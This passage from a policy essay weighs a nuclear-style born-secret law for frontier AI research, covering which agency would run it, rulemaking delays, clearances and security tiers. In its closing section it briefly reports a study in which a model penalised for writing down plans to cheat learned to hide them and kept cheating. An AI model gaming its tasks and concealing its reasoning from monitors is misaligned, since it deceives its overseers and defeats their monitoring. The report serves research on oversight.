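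The government's public role came afterwards, when the standards agency NIST announced on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. No law clearly required Anthropic to get approval before publishing mathematics, but the company had lost access to its own products under an export letter in June, so it had good reason to listen if officials asked for a delay.

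Under the authority Inman wanted in 1978, officials could have tried to suppress all four papers. That would have kept the attack from foreign governments for a time, but also from the banks, software companies and allied governments that are now choosing new codes. Secrecy is most attractive when a discovery breaks a system that people already use and cannot quickly replace. That same week, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that other discoveries, about cryptography now in use, remained unpublished. Those discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to new codes (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, December 2026). So even without a born-secret law for cryptography, researchers or officials still hold back some results while warning the people who need to act.

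### What carries over to AI

Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for containing dangerous AI, and point out that no terrorist group is known to have a nuclear weapon. The private cases give this argument only limited support. Centrifuge technology spread despite the secrecy, and even a group that knows how to build a bomb must still obtain uranium or plutonium. The cases do show that companies often accept secrecy when they deal regularly with the government.

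| | Private nuclear research | Cryptography, 1977–82 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to control | Staff of a handful of companies | Academics and a few inventors | Thousands of researchers, many of them at a few large companies |
| Who knew most | The government | The government, by its own account | The companies |
| Government's leverage | Permits, materials and contracts | Grants, patents and export licences | Contracts and export controls |
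| Main users of the results | Power companies and the military | Banks, computer users and spies | Businesses of almost every kind |

The small number of firms matters most, because an official could speak to every American company working on centrifuges in a week. Each company also needed government permission to handle enriched uranium. The largest AI companies are also few, so agreements like the one with KMS might work for them. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request suggests that these companies would often comply. But such agreements would not reach university groups or small companies, which are more like Davida and Nicolai than General Electric.

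In the nuclear cases, the government's own research was ahead, so a centrifuge company that accepted a permit could learn from the Commission's data. An AI company has much less to learn from officials about how to train a model, so officials would have to offer computing power, contracts or intelligence about threats instead. They would also find it harder to judge which discoveries mattered. Even the NSA, which could compare Davida's cipher with decades of its own work, issued a secrecy order on material that was already public.

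Voluntary secrecy has worked among competing scientists at least once. In 1940, before the government controlled their research, the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld several papers on nuclear fission. One contained a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Supporters of secrecy for AI can fairly cite this as evidence that withholding one result can have a large effect. But the physicists were few, knew one another and feared the same enemy, and the secret had to last only until the end of a war. AI researchers work for rivals who profit from being first, and their Chinese competitors have published many of their own methods.

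## Who would classify, how fast, and how secrets would be released

AI companies that profit from being first are unlikely to keep their techniques secret for long by agreement alone, so a lasting secrecy rule would need an agency to run it. No agency now has the power to run such a rule for AI techniques, so Congress would have to grant it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how explicit that law would have to be.

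### What Congress would have to say

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against a plan that would have made coal power stations cut their output or subsidise cleaner electricity. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction". The Court held that those words were too general to support a rule that could restructure the energy market, because the major questions doctrine requires clear permission from Congress for a decision of that size. Mark and Scher think the doctrine plainly applies to AI, where private investment passed $100 billion in 2024 alone.

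For 40 years, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), they decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may give weight to an agency that has reasoned carefully and kept to the same view. If Congress made "frontier AI techniques" secret without defining the term, the agency's guidance would not settle whether the term covered a faster piece of chip code, and judges in California and Virginia could reach opposite conclusions.

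Congress can avoid much of this trouble by delegating the choice openly. The Atomic Energy Act lets officials add substances to the list of special nuclear material, which widens the definition of Restricted Data without a new law. An AI statute could likewise name some fields of research and let an agency add others, provided that it gave the agency a principle to follow. The agency would need the power to:

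- add techniques to the list and take them off;
- rule on whether the statute covers a particular paper or program;
- clear people and companies to share covered techniques;
- demand information from developers and inspect their work;
- give researchers a binding assurance that they may publish.

The last power matters because the agency's opinion alone would not protect a researcher if a prosecutor or judge later read the statute differently.

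### Which agency

The Energy Department already runs the country's only born-secret system. A former deputy secretary, Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that it should have a large role in AI because it has protected nuclear secrets for nearly 80 years and has three of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department's Idaho laboratory also helps rival reactor companies while keeping each one's designs secret from the others, and an AI agency would need the same skill.

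Poneman does not propose to classify AI techniques, and he accepts that the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon fails because private companies hold most of the money and knowledge. The Department of Energy traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while AI chipmakers have moved to yearly ones. The department's rule that only its two most senior officials may classify a private discovery would also cause delays if many AI papers needed review.

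The Commerce Department knows the AI companies better. It tests their models and controls their exports, and it restricted Anthropic's models by letter only three days after they launched in June. But no other department reviewed that letter, and if Commerce were put in charge, the same officials could block a company's sales and classify its research. The department's testing centre is part of NIST, a standards agency that, as Mark and Scher point out, has no enforcement power.

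The NSA is the obvious choice for its technical skill and secure buildings, and the June 2 order already lets its director decide which models count as "covered". But it is also the worst placed to decide what to release, because an intelligence agency gains from techniques that only it knows and loses little when a hospital or a start-up cannot use them. Its secrecy order on Davida's cipher covered material already in print, which suggests that skill does not prevent overreach.

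A new commission would not also have to promote sales or read foreign messages. Congress chose this design in 1946, when it created the Atomic Energy Commission. But Mark and Scher warn that setting up an agency could take years, and it would have to hire from companies that pay far more than the government. A commission's independence can also erode. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which was one reason Congress broke it up.

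If Congress had to act soon, the Energy Department would probably be the best of these, with technical staff on loan from Commerce and with the NSA as a nonvoting adviser. The statute should let several trained officials make rulings and reserve only disputed cases for the Secretary. If there were a few years to prepare, a commission would be better.

### Automatic secrecy moves the delay

A born-secret rule classifies information as soon as it is created, which is its main attraction. But a researcher with a new result still needs to know whether she may publish it, and only an official can give her a definitive answer. A slow ruling would delay publication even if the statute never covered her result. The agency would therefore spend much of its time confirming that results are not secret.

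If 20,000 researchers each asked for one ruling every three months, and each ruling took four hours, the agency would need about 200 full-time reviewers to do 320,000 hours of work a year. That number of researchers is within Scher's estimate of those relevant to frontier AI. The reviewers would need to understand current research well enough to judge it, and most people who can do that already work for AI companies.

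Congress would also have to decide what happens when the agency misses a deadline. If researchers could then publish, an overloaded agency would let some secrets out. Making them keep waiting would suppress harmless work and give officials little reason to hurry. The statute could let researchers publish after two weeks without a reply, unless an official obtained a short extension from a court. This would make secrecy less automatic but keep researchers from waiting indefinitely.

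Rulings can reveal secrets. If the agency cleared 19 papers on a subject and refused the twentieth, rivals who learned of the refusal would know where to look. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already faced a similar problem in a private review. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR found some of the cuts hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

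An agency would be tempted to keep its rulings private and its list vague. The White House has done something similar with its voluntary testing framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Companies can tolerate this for a while because officials can brief them individually, but a graduate student deciding whether to post a paper has nobody to brief her.

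### How long a change to the rules takes

The statute's list of covered techniques would need frequent updates. Mark and Scher describe the ordinary timetable for a significant federal rule. The White House may take up to 90 days to review the proposal, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House may take up to another 90 days to review the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts 210 to 240 days. A complex rule may need 180 days of comment, which brings the total to 360. These totals exclude the time needed to draft the rule and answer the comments.

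A tracker cited by R&D World (2026) put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. At that pace, a laboratory would release four models during a 210-day review. Releases are an imperfect measure because a new model may contain no important new technique, so it is more useful to compare the review time with how long secrecy would delay rivals. If that delay is about half a year, a technique that officials take seven or eight months to add to the list will often no longer be worth hiding.

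Several exemptions could shorten this timetable. Federal law does not require public comment on rules about military or foreign affairs functions, and Mark and Scher expect that a rule classifying AI research could qualify. The executive order behind the White House review has a similar exemption, but that exemption does not cover rules on exports of non-defence goods. This would be a disadvantage of running the system through Commerce's export controls.

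An agency may also skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. According to Mark and Scher, a 2012 survey by Congress's auditors found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without advance notice. Courts do not always accept this justification. Judges upheld a 2003 rule on security risks among pilots, but a trial court ruled against the COVID-19 mask requirement for travellers, partly because it found that health officials had misused the exception. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to write the exemptions into the statute.

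Skipping public comment makes faults in a rule harder to find. In 1967, lawyers and companies used the comment period on the Atomic Energy Commission's rule for private discoveries to point out faults that the Commission's staff then spent more than a year trying to fix. An AI agency could keep some of that benefit by letting a new listing take effect at once, inviting comments afterwards, and cancelling the listing after a few months if it had not answered them.

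The Paperwork Reduction Act adds a separate process when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say that this can take up to 208 days, but their own list of steps comes to more:

| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the first notice | 60 | 60 |
| Publication of the first notice | 4 | 64 |
| Public comment | 60 | 124 |
| Approval of the second notice | 60 | 184 |
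| Publication of the second notice | 4 | 188 |
| Preparing the request | 10 | 198 |
| Checking and submitting it | 10 | 208 |
| White House review | 60 | 268 |

The 208 days do not include the final review, which brings the full process to 268 days. An agency can run the process alongside the rulemaking. The Act does not cover what government employees observe directly, so inspectors inside a company could start work before the agency had permission to send out a questionnaire.

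All these delays apply to general rules. Officials could decide on a single paper or technique in an afternoon, because such a decision is not a rule. That favours a short statutory list with quick individual rulings over a long list that the agency keeps rewriting.

### Findings that no person has read

The Atomic Energy Act assumes that a person makes a discovery and then decides what to do with it. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so a technique subject to secrecy could sit in a computer log for weeks before anyone noticed it.

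OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, contribute to its research. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46 per cent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest.

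Agents seldom produce a secret by watching a training run, but some of their other work might. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. If requests for rulings grew in proportion to that extra work, the agency that needed 200 reviewers would need more than 1,300. The true increase could be much smaller, because running time is a poor measure of discoveries, but relying on hiring alone would not be safe.

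Screening AI companies' work for techniques to keep secret would probably leave nearly all the reading to AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look and sends about 50 of them to people. That system looks for dangerous behaviour, not valuable techniques, but a secrecy screen would face the same volume.

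A statute could start a company's duties when a person reads the finding or an approved screening program flags it, whichever comes first. Before then, the company would only have to keep its agents' logs secure and stop agents from posting research on the open internet. Without such a provision, the company could hold a state secret that none of its employees know about, on servers that uncleared employees can search.

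Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such reports would at least show Congress, before it wrote a secrecy law, how much material an agency would have to screen.

### Releasing what no longer needs protection

The Energy Department keeps a running list of its declassification decisions under section 142. Mark and Scher trace these decisions to practical aims such as promoting civilian nuclear power and verifying arms control treaties. They add that physicists could readily have worked out much of what officials released. A similar public list for AI would let researchers confirm without asking anyone that a technique was unrestricted.

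The nuclear timetable would not suit AI techniques, most of which lose their value much sooner than a bomb design. If an agency reviewed its secrets one at a time, Americans would be barred from discussing many methods that were already obsolete. Automatic expiry after six months would prevent this. The agency would also have to justify any extension, which it is better placed to do than the researcher because it has the intelligence reports.

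### Why leak trials are rare

The Classified Information Procedures Act reduces the risk that a leak trial will expose the secret, because it lets judges approve summaries or substitutes for the most sensitive evidence. But the defendant must still be able to answer the charge, and even a hearing before trial can spread the information further. According to a Congressional Research Service report that Mark and Scher quote, in many cases the government may protect the secret by not prosecuting.

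The Espionage Act is also easier for prosecutors to use than the Atomic Energy Act, because they do not have to prove that information fits the technical definition of Restricted Data. That may be why they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under it. The Espionage Act also covers ordinary military secrets. Jack Teixeira pleaded guilty under it after documents he leaked on the war in Ukraine spread through Discord in 2023.

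Prosecutors have still used the Atomic Energy Act. Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, pleaded guilty in 2013 after offering weapons information to an FBI agent posing as a Venezuelan official. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, pleaded guilty in 2022 after selling submarine reactor data to another undercover agent. Because both men were dealing with government agents, the secrets went no further and the defendants' intentions were easy to prove. Their guilty pleas spared prosecutors a trial.

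Trying an AI case would be harder than trying a nuclear one. Witnesses can describe a bomb component in general terms without teaching anyone to build it, but if an AI technique fits into two sentences, an expert who explains why it meets the statute's definition has probably disclosed it. Prosecutors would have a better chance against someone who sold a large body of code to an undercover agent than against someone who mentioned an idea in conversation.

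### Detecting violations

Scher describes 28 measures for detecting or discouraging research that an international agreement had banned. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the most effective against hidden projects. A government could pay for tips. America's financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

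For companies that declare their work, Scher favours AI programs that would read code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that inspectors would not see trade secrets. Governments could also post permanent auditors at these companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power station since 1978. Inspectors could check large training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would make it harder for someone who had developed a banned technique on a few hidden chips to use it on a large cluster.

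Most of these measures suit a ban better than a secrecy law. A ban prohibits experiments, which leave traces in code and on chips. An approved researcher could legally run the same experiments under a born-secret law, and would break it only by telling someone without approval, which no chip monitor can detect. Whistleblowing and review before publication are easier to apply to a secrecy law, although review catches only people who submit their papers.

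Scher informally estimates that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but admits the figure is speculative. A secrecy law might deter open publication about as well, because authors sign their papers and most have careers to lose, but it would deter private conversation much less.

Scher warns that governments could use these monitoring tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An agency could therefore begin with the logs of companies' AI agents, and the statute could require the agency to get a warrant before reading a researcher's own messages.

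## Effects on AI companies and universities

The companies and universities that hold the secrets would do most of the work of keeping them, however an agency monitored compliance. Suppose an American company has a training recipe (a combination of methods and settings) that lets it build a frontier model with much less computing power than its rivals use, and it already sells a model trained this way. A statute copied from the Atomic Energy Act then takes effect, and the recipe fits its definition of secret information.

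### The first day

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how an imaginary company handles a similar recipe. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of training data. In the most careless version of the story, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop, and nobody records who has seen it.

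If the statute treated AI companies as nuclear law treats its licensees, an employee would break it by knowingly describing a secret technique to anyone without a clearance. Hardly anyone at the company would have a clearance on the day the statute took effect. The people who invented the technique would have done nothing wrong, but the company could not lawfully tell them about later improvements until they had clearances. It would also have to find every copy of the technique, on laptops, in backups and in the logs of its AI agents, and move them to approved systems that it probably has not built yet. It could do nothing about former employees who remember the technique.

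A researcher without clearance may not need a secret recipe itself. At a well-run company, someone on the recipe team could write her a summary of how the results vary with the data, leaving out the methods. But the Atomic Energy Act's definition covers research data about a secret design as well as the design, so an equally broad AI statute might make the summary secret too. To let research continue, a drafter would need to specify what a company may tell its uncleared staff about a secret technique.

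An AI company could probably keep selling answers from its existing model, because customers who send it questions over the internet do not receive the methods behind it. Sharing copies of the model's weights is riskier, since they can reveal some of those methods. A cloud provider that hosts a copy, or a bank that runs one in its own building, might suddenly possess a state secret. The law's drafters could prevent this by letting existing products stay on sale and treating weights as secret only if an expert could recover the technique from them.

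### Security levels 3, 4 and 5

The statute would also have to set a standard for guarding the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for AI techniques, each meant to stop a stronger attacker, but do not recommend one for any particular technique. Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and many frontier developers may already meet them.

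| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it should stop | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |
| Vetting | Background checks for sensitive jobs; software that flags unusual behaviour | Surveillance for insider risk; staff report relationships that could expose them to pressure | Clearance from a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff |
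| Facilities | Divided networks; no personal devices or removable drives for AI research | Key systems cut off from the internet; shielded rooms; biometric locks | Isolated buildings that meet the standard for highly classified intelligence |
| Travel and communication | Separate confidentiality agreements for each group of secrets | Approval for foreign travel; review of papers and social media posts; remote work only from approved offices | No remote work; tighter travel limits; possibly housing on site |
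| How Dr. Chen gets her answer | A summary through a monitored channel | A summary that two people approve, with a hidden marker to trace leaks | A summary on a physical drive, after a security officer checks it |

Companies can probably reach level 3 on their own, since defence contractors already work in much the same way. Some measures at levels 4 and 5, especially official vetting and the approval of secure buildings, may be impossible without government help. The buildings alone can take years. Level 5 would also restrict each person to one group of the most sensitive secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

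A statute that copied the nuclear rules would apply level 5's staffing restrictions to every secret technique, even those a company would otherwise guard at level 3. A better statute would set staffing restrictions separately from other security requirements, so that a company could protect a minor technique with good locks and ordinary background checks.

The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted agreed on the basic levels and on dividing secrets among separate groups of staff. They disagreed about physical measures such as shielding and soundproofing. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought these essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. Measures that would damage productivity and collaboration were also very controversial. Both camps largely accepted that strong security was necessary and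 costly, but argued about whether a given company's techniques justified the disruption. Only one of the 20 specialists had expertise in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the security measures than their effect on research.

### Who could still work on the recipe

The government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. According to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), 57 per cent of the computer and mathematical scientists with doctorates working in the United States in 2023 were born abroad. Of the full group, 71 per cent were citizens by birth or naturalisation, so roughly 28 per cent were naturalised citizens, whom the government could clear, and 29 per cent were not citizens.

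Those official figures cover much more than AI. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those at American institutions, 31 per cent had taken their first degrees in the United States and 27 per cent in China. A study cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* put the Chinese share of top AI researchers at American organisations at 38 per cent in 2022. A first degree is only a rough guide to where someone comes from, and many of them may since have become American citizens.

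The top AI companies hire many recent graduates, and visa holders earned 61 per cent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024. A citizens-only rule might exclude between three in ten and just over half of a frontier laboratory's researchers, where the upper figure is the America First Policy Institute's estimate of foreign staff. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be unable to discuss an American secret with much of its own staff unless the American and British governments agreed to share it.

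The main argument for excluding foreign staff is the risk of spying. Harris and Harris report that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that Chinese intelligence uses people with family or financial ties to China as sources. Their warning also covers American citizens with such ties, whom a citizenship rule would not exclude.

Excluding researchers could also send their knowledge abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 leading researchers who had graduated in China and were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 and ten had moved to Chinese ones. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi. A researcher whose employer bars her from her own project would have a strong reason to make the same move, and she would take what she remembers with her. Even without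 a secrecy law, 60 per cent of non-citizens with AI doctorates reported significant immigration difficulties in a survey cited in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), and many said these made them more likely to leave.

Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that laboratories can protect national security and keep recruiting foreign researchers if they vet people according to risk. The Manhattan Project did something similar. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he ran the first nuclear reactor for the project in December 1942. An AI statute could create its own clearance for non-citizens, but officials would find it harder to check someone who had spent most of her life in China than someone from Canada.

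Clearances also give officials power over a company's staff. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions on AI policy could provoke "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". An official who wanted to punish a company could also delay its employees' clearances. The statute should therefore require officials to give applicants reasons for their decisions and a way to appeal.

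### Eight months for a clearance

Citizens would wait months for a clearance. A company employee's first Top Secret clearance takes an average of 243 days, and a Secret clearance takes 197, according to figures from the Pentagon's vetting agency reported by ClearanceJobs, a careers site for cleared workers. The Top Secret figure includes 97 days of investigation and 126 days for officials to reach a decision.

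The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives a shorter investigation time, 60 days for the category that includes Top Secret cases, but it counts only the fastest 90 per cent. If both reports' figures covered the same cases, the slowest tenth would take about 430 days on average. The groups differ somewhat, so this is only a rough indication of how long a difficult case can take. Older figures are also unreliable. GAO, Congress's auditor, notes that a 2023 review found several intelligence organisations had not recorded their clearance times accurately.

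If 20,000 AI researchers applied at once, they would add about 13 per cent to the vetting agency's backlog of 152,000 investigations, which the government could probably absorb. But the eight-month wait for clearance is about as long as the computing needed for a given result has taken to halve, so a company might already be replacing a recipe by the time a new employee was allowed to see it.

A statute could give AI staff provisional access while they are vetted, as the government does for many of its own workers. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 per cent of the government workers it vets can start after a preliminary decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The statute could also let people who already know a technique continue working on it while they wait. Otherwise, the company would have to suspend most of its research on the first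 day.

### Customers, investors and open weights

The June directive against Anthropic gave investors some idea of what government controls could cost. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide use of their best models. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank called the move "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it was not temporary. Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* describes government intervention as a real threat to AI companies' earnings.

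A secrecy law might do less immediate damage, because it would restrict the technique but leave the model on sale. It could even raise the value of a company whose rivals were about to learn the technique from a published paper. But investors could not inspect a secret technique before buying shares, so they would have to trust the company's account of what it owned. Companies that hold classified material must also show the government that foreign owners do not control or unduly influence them. This could complicate fundraising, since Gulf sovereign wealth funds have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

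Customers that only use a model over the internet would notice little at first. Customers that run a model on their own computers, as some banks and hospitals prefer to, would have more difficulty. If the weights revealed a secret technique, the supplier might have to withdraw them or require customers to have security-cleared technicians and guarded server rooms. Foreign customers might then choose a Chinese model whose weights they could keep. Many American start-ups already build on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, often because of the models' performance and cost.

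The law would hinder open-weight releases most. An American company that published weights could not control who examined them, so its lawyers would probably advise against releasing any model trained with a technique that might be secret. Chinese developers would not face this legal risk. The law could therefore increase American dependence on Chinese models unless it clearly protected open releases, but clearer protection would allow outsiders to extract more techniques.

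### Whether large companies would gain

Security requirements would put small companies at a disadvantage because security costs do not shrink in proportion to a company's size. If, for illustration, an approved building and its guards cost $20 million a year, a company with 2,000 researchers would pay $10,000 per researcher, while one with 20 would pay $1 million per researcher.

At level 4, researchers working with sensitive techniques would not be allowed to use AI coding assistants that run on another company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic could install their own assistants inside their secure facilities. A start-up that relied on those assistants would have to do without or run an open-weight model, which might be much worse. As AI does more of the research, this rule alone could give the largest companies a considerable lead.

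A government programme might narrow the gap. Minutes from the Information Security Oversight Office (2026) describe a pilot that lets small defence contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a commercial provider's systems instead of building their own. For frontier AI, however, the provider would need thousands of advanced chips in a secure data centre. The most likely providers are the big cloud companies, which also develop AI or own stakes in companies that do.

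In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) makes the supporters' best case that the burden would be tolerable. Arnold, a political scientist who wrote a book criticising excessive government secrecy, wants a classification system for high-risk models and the methods used to build them. Staff would need clearances, the government would share the cost of security, and low-risk models would remain unregulated. He expects the vast majority of AI development to be unaffected.

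Arnold's tiers depend on how dangerous a model is, but the same training recipe can produce a dangerous model or a harmless one. If the recipe became secret because one company used it for a high-risk model, a start-up could no longer use it openly to build a translation app. Government money would also go mostly to the leading laboratories, as Arnold himself expects.

Supporters also reply that nuclear companies learned to work with secrets. The National Interest essay credits the 1954 Act's rules for private firms with helping America lead in nuclear technology. KMS Fusion and the owners of SILEX continued their research under secrecy. These examples are good evidence that classification does not automatically destroy an industry.

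The history of the nuclear industry is limited evidence that an existing industry could adapt to new secrecy. The access permits of 1955 gave companies knowledge that the government already held, whereas an AI statute would restrict knowledge that companies already share and sell. The nuclear industry also grew as the government relaxed secrecy. The government released a great deal of reactor technology for a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, five years before the first privately financed American nuclear power station opened.

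Large AI companies would probably gain an advantage over American start-ups because they would have the money, buildings and government contacts to comply. They would probably lose ground to foreign rivals, however, because they would lose some of their best staff and the free supply of ideas from published research. A duty to share secret techniques with other vetted companies would reduce their advantage at home.

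### Whether the government would have to pay

A company might also argue that the government had taken its property. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court applied this requirement to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' applications and could disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that a trade secret is property and that disclosing it can destroy its value. But whether there was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 federal law promised confidentiality, so the company could reasonably expect it. After Congress changed the law in 1978, Monsanto knew the new terms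 when it submitted data, so it could not claim a taking of that data.

The company with the recipe could use the same reasoning. It spent money on the recipe before the secrecy statute existed, so it has a better claim than a company that makes a discovery a year after the statute passes. A government lawyer would argue that later discoverers had fair warning. Those discoverers could answer that Monsanto chose to submit data in return for a licence to sell pesticides, while they had only done research in their own laboratories.

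The kind of restriction matters even more, because the government threatened to reveal a secret in *Monsanto*, whereas a born-secret law would help keep one.

- **The company may use the recipe but not publish or license it.** It keeps most of the value, so a claim would probably fail. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers that people already owned.
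- **Officials pass the recipe to the company's vetted competitors.** This closely resembles *Monsanto*, because the company loses the power to exclude its rivals, and a claim would be strong.
- **The law forbids the company to use the recipe at all.** The loss might be total, but courts have given governments more freedom to restrict commercial goods than land. The result would be uncertain.

Existing secrecy laws provide only partial models for compensation. The Atomic Energy Act requires compensation when the government requisitions nuclear materials or facilities, revokes a patent on a weapons invention, or gives another country Restricted Data from a private patent application. Officials may also grant an award to someone who reports a useful nuclear discovery and has no other right to payment. But the Act provides no compensation to an owner simply because her discovery is secret.

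The terms of the Invention Secrecy Act are more generous. An inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order as well as for government use of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But inventors qualify only once the patent office finds that it would otherwise have granted their application, so a company that kept its technique as a trade secret and never applied for a patent would not qualify.

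Even without a compensation clause in the statute, the company could bring a constitutional claim in the Court of Federal Claims, but a clause would make the outcome more predictable. If the company had contracts to license the recipe to two others for $50 million a year each, a secrecy order that blocked both contracts for six months would cost it $50 million, which a court could calculate. Most frontier companies would have little to claim, because they never meant to sell their recipes. Compensation would matter more to small firms whose main product is a technique.

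### Safety research and publication

University researchers have the least to gain from secrecy, because their careers depend on publishing and few of their laboratories could meet even level 3. If a doctoral student's result became secret, she could not publish that part of her thesis, and her supervisor might need a clearance to read it. Many universities refuse to host classified research on campus. Professors would probably move their students to subjects less likely to become secret well before any official asked them to.

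Researchers' caution about sharing findings would sometimes be useful. If they kept quiet for a few months about a cheap way to strip an open model's safeguards, developers could design a defence for their next models, and hospitals and other likely targets could prepare.

Safety findings often reveal something about the technique that caused the problem. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on its tasks, it learned to hide the plans and continued to cheat. Other developers could use this finding to avoid the same mistake. Under a broad secrecy law, publishing it might have been illegal because it described how a form of training affected a frontier model. A laboratory that developed the same training method independently would get no warning unless it was one of the cleared companies.

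AI companies already withhold a lot of information, as Anthropic did when it cut parts of METR's assessment. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, design or training method. A secrecy law would therefore change little about what the public learns from the largest companies.

Voluntary secrecy is easier to undo than secrecy required by law. A company can now publish a safety finding whenever it chooses, or show an outside tester its methods under a confidentiality agreement. If the technique involved were born secret, the company would need an official's permission to do either, and an employee who warned the public could face criminal charges as well as a lawsuit from the company.

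A statute might still improve official scrutiny. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that government officials were "not even allowed to talk to people at the labs", and that laboratories tried to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Congress could override such restrictions by giving cleared inspectors a right to interview staff and protecting anyone who reported a danger to the inspectors. It could also give security clearances to some academics and independent testers, and allow any researcher to publish a warning about a model's behaviour that omitted the steps needed to reproduce the technique. Other scientists would learn of the danger but could not fully check the evidence for it.
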